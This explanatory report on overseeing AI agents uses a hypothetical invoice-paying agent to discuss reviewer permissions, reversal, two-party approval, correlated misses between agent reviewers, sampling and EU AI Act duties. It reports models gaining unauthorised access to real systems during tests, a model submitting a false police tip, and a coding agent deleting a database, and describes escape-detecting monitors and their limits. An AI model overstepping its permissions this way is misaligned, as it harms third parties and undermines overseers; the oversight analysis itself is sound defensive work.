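Suppose Northfield writes two weeks after the payment to say that the $480 never arrived. The record shows that "ap-agent" paid invoice 731 with Dana's approval and within its grant. But the payment service took the bank account from the Northfield file, and the agent took the email address for the receipt from the same file. The file's history shows that both had changed the day before. Someone had changed them using the stolen login of the colleague who keeps the supplier files, so the money and the receipt went to a stranger even though every check passed.

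Somebody has to read the record, stop the agent before it pays the next altered account, try to get the $480 back and answer Northfield.

### What a reviewer must be allowed to do

Each of these steps needs a permission, and the company should assign them before a dispute begins.

| Permission | Use in the dispute over invoice 731 | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the records | Open the record of task 881 and the history of the Northfield file | Only records connected to the dispute, with no power to change them |
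| Pause the agent | Stop "ap-agent" from making further payments | The sponsor must decide within a day whether to restart it |
| Revoke a grant | Cancel three open grants to pay suppliers whose details the same login changed | No power to issue new grants |
| Reverse an effect | Ask the bank to recall the $480 | A second person must agree, and the money may return only to the company's account |
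| Decide a complaint | Tell Northfield what happened and order a new payment | Nobody who took part in the original payment may decide |

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof that someone oversees their AI systems. It says they would give better evidence by naming a reviewer and specifying which decisions that person may make, what triggers an intervention and how to escalate a problem. IAPP adds that mid-sized companies usually have a policy on keeping logs, but often can't prove that anyone knows how to retrieve them.

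If the agent is paused after sending a payment but before recording it, the books will show the invoice as unpaid, and somebody may pay it again. A pause should therefore block new calls but let the payment service finish any it has already started.

The company can give many people permission to pause the agent, since a mistaken pause usually only makes a few payments late. Restarting it and reversing payments are riskier. A dishonest reviewer could invent a dispute and send the "refund" to a personal account, so the table restricts where the money may go.

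Northfield has no login and cannot read the company's records, so it needs a way to reach someone who can. Surapani and colleagues give the right to contest an action to the user who delegated the task or the person whose data the agent handles. Northfield is neither, but it is still waiting to be paid. Anyone affected by an agent's action should therefore be able to use a complaints procedure that sets a deadline for the answer and assigns a reviewer who can change the outcome.

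### What the company can undo

The reviewer may be able to recover the payment, but not the information in the receipt.

| Effect | What the reviewer can do | When review must happen |
|---|---|---|
| A payment waiting in a queue | Cancel it | Before the bank sends it |
| A completed payment | Ask the bank or the recipient to return it | As soon as possible, since the recipient may spend or move the money |
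| A changed supplier file | Restore the earlier version | Before anyone relies on the change |
| A receipt sent to a stranger | Warn Northfield and ask the stranger to delete it | Before the agent sends it |

Reversing an action may not undo the harm. PocketOS recovered the database that its coding agent had deleted, but its customers had already gone more than a day without their bookings.

When actions are reversible, an agent can make tentative changes without waiting for approval, and the system rolls them back if a person later refuses permission. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this speculative execution. Dana's agent could queue forty payments this way, and the purchasing manager could cancel any of them before the bank's evening run. The paper leaves three design problems open: deciding which actions are reversible, limiting the burden of a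 rollback, and showing a reviewer a whole chain of actions clearly.

One irreversible step can prevent the company from fully undoing the chain. If the agent queues a payment and immediately emails Northfield a receipt, the company can cancel the payment but cannot take back the email. The agent should therefore hold the email until the payment is final.

### Separation of duty and approval by two parties

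Separation of duty means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone. At Dana's company, a purchasing manager approves invoices and Dana pays them, so a fraudulent payment needs either two dishonest people or one who deceives the other. Two-party approval is stricter, because two people must agree to the same step. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, and gave the example of a bank's safe-deposit box.

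The company's controls failed because they covered invoices but not bank details, so one login was enough to redirect Northfield's money. Under two-party approval, a second employee would have had to confirm the new account, ideally by phoning Northfield on a number on file before the change.

Both approvals must also cover the same details. If the manager approves $480 to one account and Dana approves $480 to another, the payment service has only one approval for each payment. An agent that follows Dana's instructions cannot give the second approval for Dana's own request.

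The same rules apply to the review. The colleague who keeps the supplier files should not investigate how they changed, even if that colleague was not to blame for the stolen login. Dana and the sponsor of "ap-agent" also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. A small company may have nobody else to investigate, in which case an outside accountant could do it.

### When both reviewers are agents

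Gekker and colleagues argue that having one agent prepare a payment and another approve it gives weaker protection than having two people do so. Their July 2026 agenda for AI security, which draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, ranks better permission frameworks for agents as its third most important priority.

One argument is that a second approval helps only if the second reviewer tends to make different mistakes and knows different things. Two agents trained on similar data probably share blind spots, and the same malicious text may fool both.

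The arithmetic depends on how often the second reviewer misses an error that the first has already missed:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors.

| How the misses overlap | Second reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 10% of what the first missed | 1% of all errors |
| They partly coincide | 50% of what the first missed | 5% |
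| They coincide completely | 100% of what the first missed | 10% |

In the last row, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first misses. If the company's 200 agents take eight million actions a year and one in a thousand is harmful, two independent reviewers would let through 80 harmful actions a year, while two that miss the same actions would let through 800. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the difference, because each would catch 90% in either case. The company has to test both on the same harmful actions and count how many both miss.

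Giving reviewers different information matters as much as choosing reviewers that make different errors. Two agents that read the altered Northfield file would both find the bank account correct, even if different companies had built them. A purchasing manager who had spoken to Northfield last week might know that it hadn't changed banks. A simple program could also help by holding every payment to an account less than 30 days old.

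Gekker and colleagues recommend against relying on review by other agents as the main safeguard, and prefer human review, limits built into hardware or mathematical proof. They support this with an argument and do not measure how strongly agents' errors coincide. Some of them disclose that they work for companies that sell security assessments or oversight tools for agents. Several of the others work for RAND, a research organisation, which had independent reviewers check for bias.

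Human review is not necessarily better, however. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, adding the testers' refusals to the automatic reviewer's would have cut the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110. If the testers' misses had been independent of the reviewer's, the number would have fallen to about 100. The problem was therefore mainly that the testers caught so little, and only in small part that they missed the same commands as the reviewer. A person is most useful as a second reviewer when there are few cases and they can check something the model can't, for example by phoning the supplier.

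### Review before, during and after the act

Only review before an action can prevent a disclosure, but it makes the agent wait and causes consent fatigue when people have to do too much of it. Gekker and colleagues expect reviewers' attention to become the main limit as agents ask for more approvals. They suggest showing a short summary with the details underneath, and a way to check the summary against the original data. For invoice 731, the summary "Pay Northfield $480" would be accurate but omit the most important fact, that the account was one day old.

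Review while an agent is acting has to be automatic, because a payment takes seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A similar arrangement makes sense for payments, where a program can stop the agent at once and a person can then take an hour to decide whether to restart it.

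People can review far more actions afterward than beforehand, but by then it is too late to prevent some effects. If the agent makes 40 payments a day and someone reviews them ten working days later, 400 payments may go to altered accounts before anyone notices the first.

If 200 agents each made 40 payments a day, reviewing every payment for two minutes would take 34 people who did nothing else. How well a random sample works instead depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose one agent makes 10,000 payments a year, and the auditor reads 5% of them. If 500 payments are wrong, the sample will contain about 25, enough for a fair estimate of the error rate. If only ten are wrong, the chance of seeing even one is:

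1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Sampling is useful for measuring common mistakes but not good at finding a rare fraud, so the company could add human review of every payment to a new account to its sampling and automatic checks.

Anthropic's search of its own records shows what full review by software can involve. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) and found three of the cases. That search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as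 severe.

Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at one a minute would take a person about 77 working years, so using a model was the only realistic option. But Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models, the arrangement Gekker and colleagues warn about. The search found all four known cases again, which is reassuring, though four is a small test.

Someone needs to be responsible for reviewing logs, even when they are complete. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about incidents of this kind, US Representative Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". According to the letter, Anthropic had not answered the question when the office first asked it in August.

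### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a police site and had a form for collecting information from the public. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

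Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's admission that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions allowed anything they didn't prohibit. A system with fail-safe defaults would have blocked any form submission that no one had allowed.

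| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 8 October | The company and the police meet | 82 |

The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The tip was in the police site's records throughout, and officers found it there once Anthropic told them. Until then they had no reason to look, because the tip appeared to come from a person, and they could not contest an action they did not know about. Only Anthropic could stop the testing process that had produced the tip.

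The tip did little damage. It went to spam and never reached investigators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police credited their safeguards, though ABC News notes that officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. If a detective had spent a week looking for the invented stranger, nobody could have recovered that time.

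Review came too late in this case. If Anthropic had found the tip the next morning, it could have warned the police before anyone acted on it and stopped the test before it reached other sites, but preventing the tip itself would have required a check before submission. Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It has also turned off internet access for Claude in all internal tests until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects of this and similar cases as minimal.

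### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties, but only for "high-risk" systems. It divides the duties between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | People must be able to monitor the system, intervene and interrupt it |
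| 19 | Providers must keep the logs |
| 26 | Deployers must monitor the system, assign people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months |

Article 26 comes closest to requiring a reviewer with real power. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary adds that deployers must report risks and incidents to the provider and the authorities, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. People who are told this are better placed to complain than the Philadelphia police were.

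The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control, according to the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces, so a company whose agent runs on a supplier's servers may have little to keep. Deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for an auditor who examines November's payments the following June.

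These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields. These fields include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to The National Law Review. For AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties will now apply from 2 August 2028.

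Many agents will remain outside the high-risk duties even then. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices, for example, is not in a listed field merely because it handles money. Agents that do work in a listed field may still be exempt. Surapani and colleagues explain that Article 6(3) exempts systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or only prepare for an assessment. The exemption applies only if the system does not materially influence the decision and does not profile people. An agent that converts job applications to a standard format might therefore be exempt, while one that ranks the applicants would not be.

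The Act requires results such as traceability and human oversight for high-risk systems, but leaves the technical design to companies. Surapani and colleagues stress that no regulation requires the seven measures they propose for authorising agents.

Other laws can still apply to agents outside these rules. For example, if the receipt for invoice 731 contained the name of a Northfield employee, sending it to a stranger could be a personal data breach under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The company would then have to work out what the agent had disclosed and to whom, even though the AI Act did not require it to keep the log.
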